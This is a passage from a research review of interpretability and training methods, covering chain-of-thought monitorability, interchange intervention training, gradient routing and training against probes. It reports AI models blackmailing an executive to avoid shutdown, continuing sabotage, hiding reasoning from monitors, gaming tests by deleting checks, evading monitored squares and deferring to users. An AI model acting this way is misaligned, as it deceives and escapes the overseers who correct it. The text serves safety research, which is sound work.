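In one test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Its reply ignored them and described invented research progress. While the model was reading the results, the lens showed the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which didn't appear in the reply. The model seems to have recognised that the results were fake without saying so, although the researchers didn't intervene to check that this was why it ignored them.

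In another test, the written reasoning did reflect a suspicion that affected the model's behavior. Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and in 71% of runs it wrote that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", this fell to 3%, perhaps partly because the model could no longer easily produce those words. The change in blackmail attempts is more informative: they rose from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180. The suspicion was therefore one of the things that kept the model from blackmail, though probably not the main one, since it still refused in most runs.

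The study also supports the objection that removing a model's written reasoning to test it may change the method being studied. The researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position while Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems. The model's score fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. They infer that writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them in the J-space. If so, a model that has to answer without writing does some of those steps internally instead. A correct answer then shows that the model has an internal method, but not that it was using this method when it wrote out its reasoning. Part of the difference in scores may come from the experiment's design, because the researchers left in place the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens. This would often have protected an intermediate result just as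 the model was about to write it.

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many thoughts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in whole sentences, but its descriptions can include made-up claims. The lens finds little in the first third of the layers, and the lens researchers don't know whether this is because there is little to find. They also warn that a harmful behaviour could become so practised that it bypasses the J-space, as writing Spanish does.

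### Less to read in newer models

By late 2026, developers were finding that their models needed written reasoning less. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test this, a second model reads the chain and answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or which steps it took to solve a problem. The score depends on how often the monitor detects a behavior that occurred and how often it correctly reports that a behavior did not occur. If we multiply the two rates, a monitor with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.72.

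Astra scored lower than Sol at most chain lengths, mainly because it wrote shorter chains, and more often empty or nearly empty ones, which gave the monitor less evidence. Most of the gap closed with longer chains, but it persisted in two sets of tests. In those tests, changes to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the chain gave reasons that seemed unrelated to those changes, much as in Turpin and colleagues' experiments. In two other comparisons, Astra's final answers mentioned what had influenced them more often than Sol's did.

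OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about their chains, such as to avoid certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The chain contained none of the reasoning behind the answer, although recalling a name may not require any written reasoning.

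OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has so much more control. The increase came during reinforcement learning, alongside a greater ability to solve problems without writing anything. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise the content of the chains to any significant extent, and that changes in architecture don't explain the increase. The news site Forkast does link Astra's less legible reasoning to an architectural design called recurrent depth, in which a model reuses layers before it produces a token, giving it more unwritten steps.

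A model's chain of thought can still reveal something that its answer hides. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a forum post, describes a test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected organisations in April 2026. Researchers had the model take over tasks in which someone had already begun to undermine a research project. When it continued the sabotage, it was much more likely than earlier Claude models to produce outputs that conflicted with its chain of thought. A monitor that saw only the outputs could have missed this.

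How much protection this gives depends on which tasks still require written reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, and concludes that Astra can probably evade monitors mainly on tasks it can do without written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on LessWrong, calls OpenAI's claims that Astra can't hide its reasoning this way unjustified. The caution seems right, because failing to find hidden reasoning is weak evidence that a model can't produce it. Even if OpenAI is correct, the range of tasks that don't need written reasoning is growing. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that, without written reasoning, Astra may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could.

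## Training a network to compute in a chosen way

Developers who can read less of a model's reasoning could try to train the model so that its internal steps are acceptable to begin with. An aligned pathway is an internal pathway that matches the reasoning the developers specified or permit. They might have one of three targets in mind:

1. The network runs a specified algorithm, such as column addition.
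2. The network doesn't rely on a forbidden consideration. For example, the mention of a demographic group shouldn't affect whether a model refuses a request.
3. The network's stated reasons match its actual ones, whatever those are.

A network can meet one target and miss another. For example, it could add numbers column by column, as intended, but produce an explanation that describes looking up the sums. A model's explanation could also correctly state that it refused a request because the request mentioned a particular group, even though the model was not supposed to use that reason.

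### What rewarding outputs leaves open

The argument that ordinary training can't guarantee any of these targets has three premises:

1. Training adjusts the weights to improve a score that depends only on the network's outputs.
2. Networks with different pathways can produce the same outputs on all the training data.
3. Networks that produce the same outputs get the same score.

A good score therefore doesn't show which of these pathways a network has.

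The first premise is true of nearly all current training, and the third follows from it. The second is easy to illustrate for each target. The table adder and the column adder give the same answer for every sum of two numbers below 100. A model that refuses toxic requests gives the same outputs on the training data as one that refuses requests about certain groups, if toxicity and mentions of those groups always occur together in that data. Stated reasons are also outputs, and the same text can accompany different computations. A model trained on people's explanations can learn to write about carrying a 1 and still add in another way.

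We can conclude from this argument only that developers can't tell from the score whether a network has learned the pathway they want. They may still get that pathway without specifying it, because the architecture and starting weights make some pathways easier for training to reach than others.

One reply is to use more varied data. The table adder scores worse than the column adder on sums above 100, and a model that refuses requests because they mention demographic groups scores worse on harmless requests that mention them. This reply is strong for forbidden considerations, because a consideration makes no difference to what the model does if changing it never changes the output on any input.

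But the data have to include the cases on which the pathways disagree, and the score has to be right about them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the score was wrong. The researchers gave the open model Qwen3-8B puzzles in which it had to combine some numbers into an expression with a given value. The model also returned the code that tested its solution, and it got full reward if the solution passed. It could therefore cheat by returning a test that always passes, or by deleting the check that it had used each number once. A monitor detected only the always-passing tests. When the researchers penalised these, the model stopped writing them, so the monitor no longer detected any cheating, even though the model deleted the number check in about 26% of its attempts.

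*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that should go to the diamond in a grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The trainers can identify the square it reaches only if they are monitoring that square, but the agent can see in advance which squares they monitor. They rewarded it for reaching any square except a monitored ghost, and it learned to avoid monitored ghosts and head for nearby unmonitored ones. Neither a different reward nor more data of this kind would fix this, because the trainers can't tell an unmonitored ghost from an unmonitored diamond and so must reward both equally.

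Varied data also can't help when two algorithms give the same answer on every possible input. In the pairs task with inputs of 0 and 1, for example, a network that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4 is always right. A developer who wants the network to compare the members of each pair instead has to train it on something besides the answers to ordinary questions.

### Training on swapped activations

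Interchange intervention training adds such a signal. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. It makes the same kind of swap between a base and a source input as distributed alignment search, which looks for an algorithm's variables in a finished network. Here, researchers assign a group of units to each variable beforehand, then adjust the network's weights to make the algorithm's answer more probable after each swap.

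For the pairs task, suppose that units h1 and h2 should hold B1, which records whether the first pair matches, and that h3 and h4 should hold B2, which does the same for the second pair. With b for the base and s for the source, the loss is

loss = −Σ [log p(c1 | b, with h1 and h2 from s) + log p(c2 | b, with h3 and h4 from s)]

Here c1 is the algorithm's answer on b when B1 is set to its value on s, and c2 is its answer when B2 is set to its value on s. The sum runs over all 256 ordered pairs of inputs. When b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so these terms are the ordinary training loss.

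A network might instead compare crosswise, with h1 and h2 recording whether A1 equals A3, and h3 and h4 whether A2 equals A4. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0). With B1 from the source, neither pair matches, so c1 is "yes". But h1 and h2, copied from the source, record that A1 and A3 differ, while h3 and h4, still from the base, record that A2 and A4 are equal, so the network answers "no". If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.1, this term adds 2.3 to the loss. A network that compared the right digits and gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 would add 0.1. The crosswise network fails half of the swaps, although it answers every ordinary question correctly.

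Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The match can become perfect before the loss reaches zero. In their example, a two-unit network already computed correctly whether two inputs were both 1, and one step of the new training raised its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from 81.25% to 100%.

In their first full experiment, they trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. For example, a 2 points to the top right and a 5 to the bottom left. The test included digits in positions where they had never appeared during training, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right.

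| Training | Correct on test | IIA on test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus recombined images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| With swaps, including between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| With swaps within the same position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The network in the last row had an IIA of 99.5% on its training images, so a near-perfect match on training images does not guarantee one on new images. Training succeeded when the researchers also copied activations between positions, such as from a 1 at the bottom left to the top right. These swaps expose the later layers to the combinations missing from the training images. Recombining the images does much the same, which is probably why it worked nearly as well.

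Varied data therefore improved both the pathway and the answers in this task, but only the answers in a language task. For the language task, the researchers fine-tuned a BERT language model to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Recombining parts of the training sentences led to perfect answers but a very low IIA, while training with swaps brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%. The low IIA shows that the model didn't store the variable in the assigned units, though it may have stored the variable elsewhere.

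Interchange intervention training comes closer than the other methods in this section to forcing the network to use a particular pathway. The assigned units have to determine the answer, so a second pathway can remain only if the assigned units override it whenever the two would give different answers. But the training doesn't control how the network computes the values in those units, so h1 and h2 could hold the result of a table lookup.

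The method didn't reduce accuracy in any of the three tasks that Geiger and colleagues tried, the largest of which used BERT. However, it requires researchers to know the algorithm, and nobody has a suitable one for most of what a large language model does. Researchers must also choose where in the network to put each variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to medical data, notes that different assignments can give different results. In the digit experiment, assigning the variables to later layers was ineffective.

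The same training can also help make a model's stated reasons accurate. *CAuSE* (2025) uses it to make written explanations of a classifier's decisions match the steps the classifier took to reach them.

### Choosing where a network learns

Gradient routing doesn't require an algorithm. Researchers choose which parts of a network may learn from which examples, and can later delete the parts that learned something unwanted. In its simplest form, the update is

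change in weight = −learning rate × mask × gradient

The mask is 1 if the current example may update the weight and 0 if it may not. The network still uses all its parts to compute its answer. Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to the gradients of activations. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead masked the gradients of the weights, as in the formula, and got a cleaner separation.

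In the grid with the diamond and the ghost, Cloud and colleagues gave the agent two modules, one for each kind of square. When the agent reached a monitored square, they updated only the matching module. In all other episodes, they trained the network normally. After training, they used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares monitored, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much monitoring.

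This works even though most episodes have no label. Cloud and colleagues attribute that to an effect they call absorption. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed learning about the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. That number also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't routed. They suggest that once one part of a network has a useful feature, the feature also reduces errors on related examples, so training does less to make the rest of the network learn it again. If this is right, absorption makes a second route less likely but doesn't rule it out.

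Most of the early experiments removed knowledge rather than a way of reasoning. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to viruses to a small group of neurons in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, deleted those neurons after training, and then briefly retrained the model. Its loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on hazardous biology texts, compared with 0.03 higher on ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, which slowed its learning of other subjects by about 6%. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training to recover the biology, compared with 13 million after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses similar masks to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts of a mixture-of-experts model.

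Ward and colleagues used routing to stop the cheating in their number puzzles. They added two sets of neurons to every MLP, one to keep and one to delete. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the set to be deleted, and all other attempts updated both sets. The monitor never changed the reward, so the model gained nothing by avoiding detection. The researchers also switched off the set to be deleted and trained the other set on separate programming problems where the model could not cheat.

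Before the deletion, the model wrote always-passing tests in up to 38% of its attempts. Afterwards, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the model was trained without routing, deleting the same neurons left cheating at about 22%, so the routing was important. A variant that learns from recorded examples also prevented cheating in Qwen3-32B.

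Routing forces learning from chosen examples into chosen weights, but it doesn't determine what those weights compute. The neurons the researchers keep can still learn from undetected cheating, although this didn't happen in the puzzles. Deleting the new neurons also can't remove a tendency the original model already had. Routing can also reduce performance more than it did in Shilov and colleagues' experiment. In a small model trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues found that performance on the stories they wanted to keep fell in proportion to the amount of data they routed.

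### Removing directions during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", so the training score doesn't distinguish between them.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to make the unwanted explanation unavailable during training:

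1. Find the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
2. Whenever the model runs during fine-tuning, remove the part of each activation h that lies along such a direction d.
3. Train the weights to give the desired output without that part.
4. Stop removing it once training ends.

For a direction of length 1, the removal is

new h = h − (h · d)d

The activation (5, 5) has a reading of 7 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The formula subtracts (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of 0. A stronger reading along this direction can't improve the training score, so the weights have to fit the examples in some other way.

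Drake and Eberstadt tested the same kind of procedure in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). They removed the direction for a misaligned persona throughout a low-rank fine-tune, which trains a small set of added weights. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction, and the model kept its coding skill. When they removed the persona direction while training all the weights of a model with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 21.4% to 9.8%. Nearly half the misalignment remained, which suggests that it can also arise without that direction.

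Drake and Eberstadt also tried pushing activations away from the persona direction during training instead of removing the component. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Training may have adjusted the weights to counteract the push by strengthening the persona, which would leave it too strong once the push stopped. Each condition was trained only once, so the result could be due to chance.

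Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise unwanted features instead of removing them. They first look for features that can cause misbehaviour when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when weakened in a misaligned one. They then fine-tune with

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activation in the model during training, z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If z₀ is 0.5, a rise to 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.09λ, while a fall to 0.3 adds nothing. For features that become weaker in misaligned models, the penalty applies to falls instead.

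They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six kinds of bad training examples, such as incorrect financial advice. The model was supposed to learn the bad advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere. On average, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%.

After much longer training, the misalignment returned despite the penalty. Activation patching results were consistent with a route through other features or layers. Removal and penalties can both block a route that researchers have found, but training may still reward another route that has the same effect. Both methods are suited to stopping a model from using a forbidden consideration, provided that researchers find all the important ways the model represents it.

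### Making the pathway smaller

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make whatever pathway a network learns easier to read, without imposing a particular one. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number kept during training until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

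The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held everything outside it at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same general performance. Deleting the circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

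The quotation circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks and another records whether the mark is single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. This led to the prediction that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the full model did often fail to add the second closing bracket when nested lists were long. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that they use a similar method.

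A small circuit may not be the only part of a model that can produce an answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits of 20 neurons on 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Removing the circuit reduced the probability of the model's answer at least fivefold in 11 cases. For some of the other prompts, the circuit reproduced the answer by itself, but the answer kept much of its probability when the circuit was removed, so the model had redundant pathways.

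The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed for training. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable ordinary ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models have a clear meaning, far more than in ordinary models, but this doesn't reduce the computation needed to train them.

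Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed a sparse model's record of the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Bridges could let researchers study a narrow behaviour in a larger model without making the whole model sparse, although the evidence so far comes from small models.

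### Training on reflections the model never writes

Counterfactual reflection training works through text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers had found that models reason silently with concepts they are disposed to put into words. If so, changing what a model would write if someone asked it to reflect might change how it reasons when nobody asks. They tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5:

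1. Take ten thousand tasks, have the model work on each, and cut off the record partway through.
2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Have the model write a reflection based on 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Then remove the principles from the record.
4. Train the model to write that reflection, with no loss on the rest of the record.

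They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model took over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly planted one. The model had to summarise the progress so far. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real. In the other test, the model played a professional with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate a client's risks. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

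The Jacobian lens showed that concepts such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more active before the model began its answer. When the researchers removed 176 of these lens vectors in the first test, the trained model's score rose from 0.07 to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. The new concepts therefore seem to account for most of the improvement. In the second test, removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also the original's from 0.38 to 0.48. The second result is weaker evidence because some of the increase was not specific to what the training had added.

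The training made honest considerations available, and the model appears to have used them, but nothing forces it to. On the second test, much of the improvement remained after the removal, so the improvement must also have depended on something else. Both tests measure honesty, so they can't show whether the training weakened other abilities. The training also doesn't check whether a reflection correctly describes what the model was doing when the record stopped.

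*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) addresses stated reasons more directly. A second model, the simulator, reads a chain of thought and predicts how the first model would answer altered versions of the question. The training rewards chains that make these predictions accurate. For example, if a hint determined the answer, a chain that includes this fact helps the simulator predict the answer without the hint. The reward still depends on outputs, although it compares them across related questions. Two pathways that give the same answers to all the altered questions would earn the same reward, so a chain can help the simulator predict the model's answers accurately and still misdescribe how the model computes them.

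## Using readings of a model's internals as a training signal

Counterfactual simulation training scores a written explanation by how well it predicts the model's other answers. Developers could instead reward the model when a probe of its activations detects the reasoning that the explanation describes. They could also use a probe's reading directly as the reward signal, for example by penalising the model whenever the probe detects dishonesty. Both methods work only if the probe stays accurate while training changes the network it reads.

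### How a reward can spoil a reading

The argument that the probe won't stay accurate has three premises:

1. A probe measures something that usually accompanies a property, such as dishonesty, rather than the property itself.
2. Training favours any change that improves the probe's reading, whether or not the property changes too.
3. Some changes improve the reading but leave the property as it was.

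A good reading from a probe may be weaker evidence after a model has been trained against that probe than it was before. Suppose a model tells 100 lies in a test and the probe flags 90 of them. After training that penalises flagged lies, the model might tell no lies, or it might tell 60 that the probe misses. The probe flags nothing in either case, so the developers can no longer use it to tell whether the training worked.

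The first premise is hard to dispute, since a probe can read a carry from a network that adds without carrying. The third is probably true of any imperfect probe. But we can't tell from the argument which change training will produce. If telling the truth is easier to learn than telling lies that the probe misses, the reading could stay accurate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" in 2025, while the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in 2026 that it is reasonable to study.

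Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some tools out of training and using them only as checks, although two probes trained on the same labels may make the same mistakes. They can also intervene on the trained model to see whether the information the probe reads still affects the answer, but this requires knowing which step to change. Finally, they can limit how far training moves the model from its original state, but this also restricts the changes they want.

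### Rewarding text that matches the activations

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that matched a probe's reading of the activations. For each of three tasks, they chose one strategy and checked whether it appeared in the text and whether a probe detected it.

| Task | Strategy | When the text counts as showing it | What the probe detects |
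|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Find the linking person or thing first | It names the right link | The link, at the words for the question's subject |
| Misleading hints | Rely on the hint | A second model finds signs of the hint in it | Whether the hint influenced the answer |
| Two-digit multiplication | Add up the written partial products | The products add up to the written answer | Whether the sum depends on the written products |

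To name the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse, a model can first identify Justin Bieber. To compute 62 × 79, it can write the partial products 558 and 4,340 and add them to get 4,898. To train the multiplication probe, the researchers changed one of the written products and recorded whether the model's sum changed by the same amount.

Their measure, CoT-Interpretability Alignment (CIA), is a macro F1 score. It is calculated separately for "yes" (the strategy is present) and "no" (it is absent), then averaged:

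F1 = 2 × agreements / (2 × agreements + disagreements)

On the hint task, the text and the probe both indicated "yes" in 3.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers, both indicated "no" in 77.2% and disagreed in 19.1%. This gives an F1 of 0.28 for "yes" and 0.89 for "no", and the CIA score is their average, about 0.59. Averaging matters because hints rarely influenced this model. Text that never mentioned a hint would have agreed with the probe 86% of the time but scored only 0.46.

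Hong and colleagues compared three training methods. In rejection sampling, they drew many answers from the original model, kept those in which text and probe agreed, and fine-tuned the model on them. For the other two methods, DPO and GRPO, they gave each answer one point for being correct and one point if text and probe agreed. DPO trains a model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, while GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers scoring above their group's average.

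| Task and model | Before training | Rejection sampling | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.467 | 0.587 | 0.523 | 0.516 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen3-8B | 0.511 | 0.712 | 0.549 | 0.539 |
| Two-step questions, Gemma-2-9B | 0.448 | 0.689 | 0.551 | 0.574 |
| Hints, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.595 | 0.648 | 0.689 | 0.615 |
| Hints, Qwen3-8B | 0.586 | 0.639 | 0.707 | 0.624 |
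| Hints, Gemma-2-9B | 0.574 | 0.652 | 0.729 | 0.638 |
| Multiplication, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.692 | 0.650 | 0.521 |
| Multiplication, Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 0.655 | 0.678 | 0.625 |
| Multiplication, Gemma-2-9B | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.870 | 0.778 |

The best method for each task and model raised the CIA score by 25.5% on average. GRPO had the smallest gains in most cases and lowered Llama's score on multiplication. Accuracy barely fell on two-step questions and hints, and it rose on multiplication. With rejection sampling, for example, Gemma's multiplication accuracy rose from 63% to 81%. Rewarding correct answers alone left the CIA score close to its original level or lower.

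### Changed computation or changed reports

A higher score could mean that the model computes differently, that it describes the same computation differently, or that it has only learned to produce probe readings that raise the score. To find out which, Hong and colleagues intervened on the models before and after training, focusing on the questions where text and probe had come to agree.

In multiplication problems, they altered the partial products the models had written. This changed the output in 29% of cases before training and 72% afterwards. The models had often recalled the answer directly, whatever they wrote, but after training they more often calculated it from the written products.

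In the other two tasks, training mostly changed what the models reported. For two-step questions, the researchers replaced the activation that represented the link between the steps with one from another question, which changed the output in 61.2% of cases before training and 64.5% after. In the hint task, removing the hint changed the output in 59.5% of cases before training and 62.7% after. Training a model to say when it followed a misleading hint makes it easier to monitor but doesn't stop it from following the hint.

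The 72% figure probably overstates how much training changed the models overall, because the researchers selected these questions by how their classification had changed. The increase was smaller across the whole test set. But the result counters the suspicion that the models had only learned to satisfy the probe, because interventions usually confirmed a new way of computing when the probe indicated one.

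The improvements in reporting are harder to interpret. On the hint task, Qwen3-8B's largest change was to stop mentioning hints that hadn't influenced its answer. The second model, which judged the text, counted any sign that Qwen had noticed the hint as a mention, even a sentence rejecting the hint as wrong. Such a sentence can be true, so the reward may have discouraged some accurate statements.

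On two-step questions, Qwen mostly stopped claiming links that the probe hadn't detected. The probe read only positions before the text named the link, so an accurate claim counted against the model if it worked out the link later and then used it. The multiplication score counts a model as inconsistent if it actually adds its written products but makes a mistake in the addition, so some of the gain in that score may come from better arithmetic.

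For each task, Hong and colleagues also measured the trained models with a second tool that they had kept out of the models' training. The scores from these second tools rose for every model, task and method. This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on one probe, except on the hint task, where the second tool was the behavioural test that had supplied the probe's training labels.

The probes were right on 83% to 91% of held-out examples. If a probe is wrong 15% of the time and "yes" and "no" are equally common, even a model whose text always matches its computation would score only about 0.85. The method also assumes that each task has one correct strategy. Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers by estimating the size of the answer and working out its last digit separately. A model that multiplied in a similar way would be counted as recalling the answer.

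The tasks were short, and training transferred only partly between them. Training on two-step questions helped with hints and vice versa, but training on either didn't help much with multiplication, and training on multiplication didn't help much with either. When Qwen3-8B wrote a long chain of thought before answering, its score on hints started at 0.352, and training raised it by only about 0.05. The researchers also had to retrain the probe for these longer chains because the original was less accurate on them. A reading that works for short answers may therefore not work for long reasoning by the same model.

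### Rewarding text that predicts other answers

Hase and Potts avoid the problem of a changing probe by never reading the activations. Their reward depends only on the simulator's predictions. They say they don't mind which evidence the model relies on, as long as its chain of thought reports it.

They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on questions about whether one sentence implies another, with hints added. Before training, a monitor reading the model's chains of thought caught 12% of the answers that a hint had changed. Afterwards, it caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she thought it wasn't. The trained model argued that it was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered that it wasn't. As in Hong and colleagues' hint task, training made the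 model disclose the influence on its answers more often, but the model still deferred to the user.

When a chain of thought misled the simulator, the model rewrote it to admit the hint's influence, and the researchers trained on the rewrites that let the simulator predict correctly. This method took two hours to reach a score that took reinforcement learning alone over ten hours, and it generalised better to new kinds of hint.

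The gains were narrow, however. When a hint argued against an answer instead of for one, the monitoring score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for ordinary hints. For questions altered in more general ways, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by about two percentage points. On two of the four datasets, it rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict even without the chain. Gains from training on hints also did not carry over to altered questions, or the other way around. The models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence rather than to describe their reasoning in general.

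The two approaches could complement each other. Hase and Potts's training doesn't use probes, so researchers can still use them as a separate check on the result. Unlike the simulator, Hong and colleagues' reward can address whether the model took a particular internal step when another route would have given the same answers to every altered question.

### When the reading held up and when it failed

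Other researchers have used a probe's reading as the reward without comparing it with any text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false claims. The reward came from probes that read the original model's activations and estimated whether each correction had succeeded. False claims fell by 58%. Only 10 points of that drop came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate.

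In this case, the probes still worked after training, selecting good corrections about equally well whether they read the trained model or the original. The trained model also made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Prasad and colleagues warn that further training might change the result.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce fewer harmful answers by lowering a probe's reading of harmfulness. When they kept the probe fixed during training, its reading soon indicated complete success, but the model went on giving harmful answers. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much less common. In a similar experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. After training,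 new probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as in the original models.

But an answer can get a low reading for harm without being a good answer. The models trained against harmfulness almost never refused openly. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many answers were garbled. The honesty training didn't have this side effect.

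Success may depend partly on how developers use the reading in training. They can use it only to decide which answers to reinforce, or they can also adjust the weights to change the reading directly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that the original probe stayed largely reliable under the first approach. In an experiment on cheating, the second approach stopped the cheating but made the original probe much less reliable, although a newly trained probe worked.

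Fel and colleagues also repeated the harmfulness experiment with rewards read from a fixed copy of the original model. At the same level of usefulness, this reduced harm more than continually updated probes did, and it left the trained model easier to monitor. This result doesn't contradict the failure Libon and colleagues found, because the fixed probe in that study read a model that kept changing.

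These rewards mostly target what a model expresses. Fel and colleagues also penalise what it relies on, which is closer to controlling a pathway. A model that screens job applications may recognise an applicant's gender, for instance, but its score shouldn't depend on it. They train with

loss = task loss + λ × average of v²

where v measures how much the output responds to the concept. In one version, v is the change in the output when the model's reading of the concept is replaced with the reading from another example. If swapping in another applicant's gender changes the score from 0.7 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.04λ. Like interchange intervention training, this makes an intervention part of the training, but it requires only a direction for the unwanted concept, not a whole algorithm.

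One experiment applied the penalty to an image classifier whose training photographs showed every waterbird against water and every landbird against land. Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, and different versions of the penalty raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. With some versions, the original probe could still read the background almost perfectly, while with others it did little better than chance. The accuracy gain therefore couldn't be used to tell whether the probe still worked.

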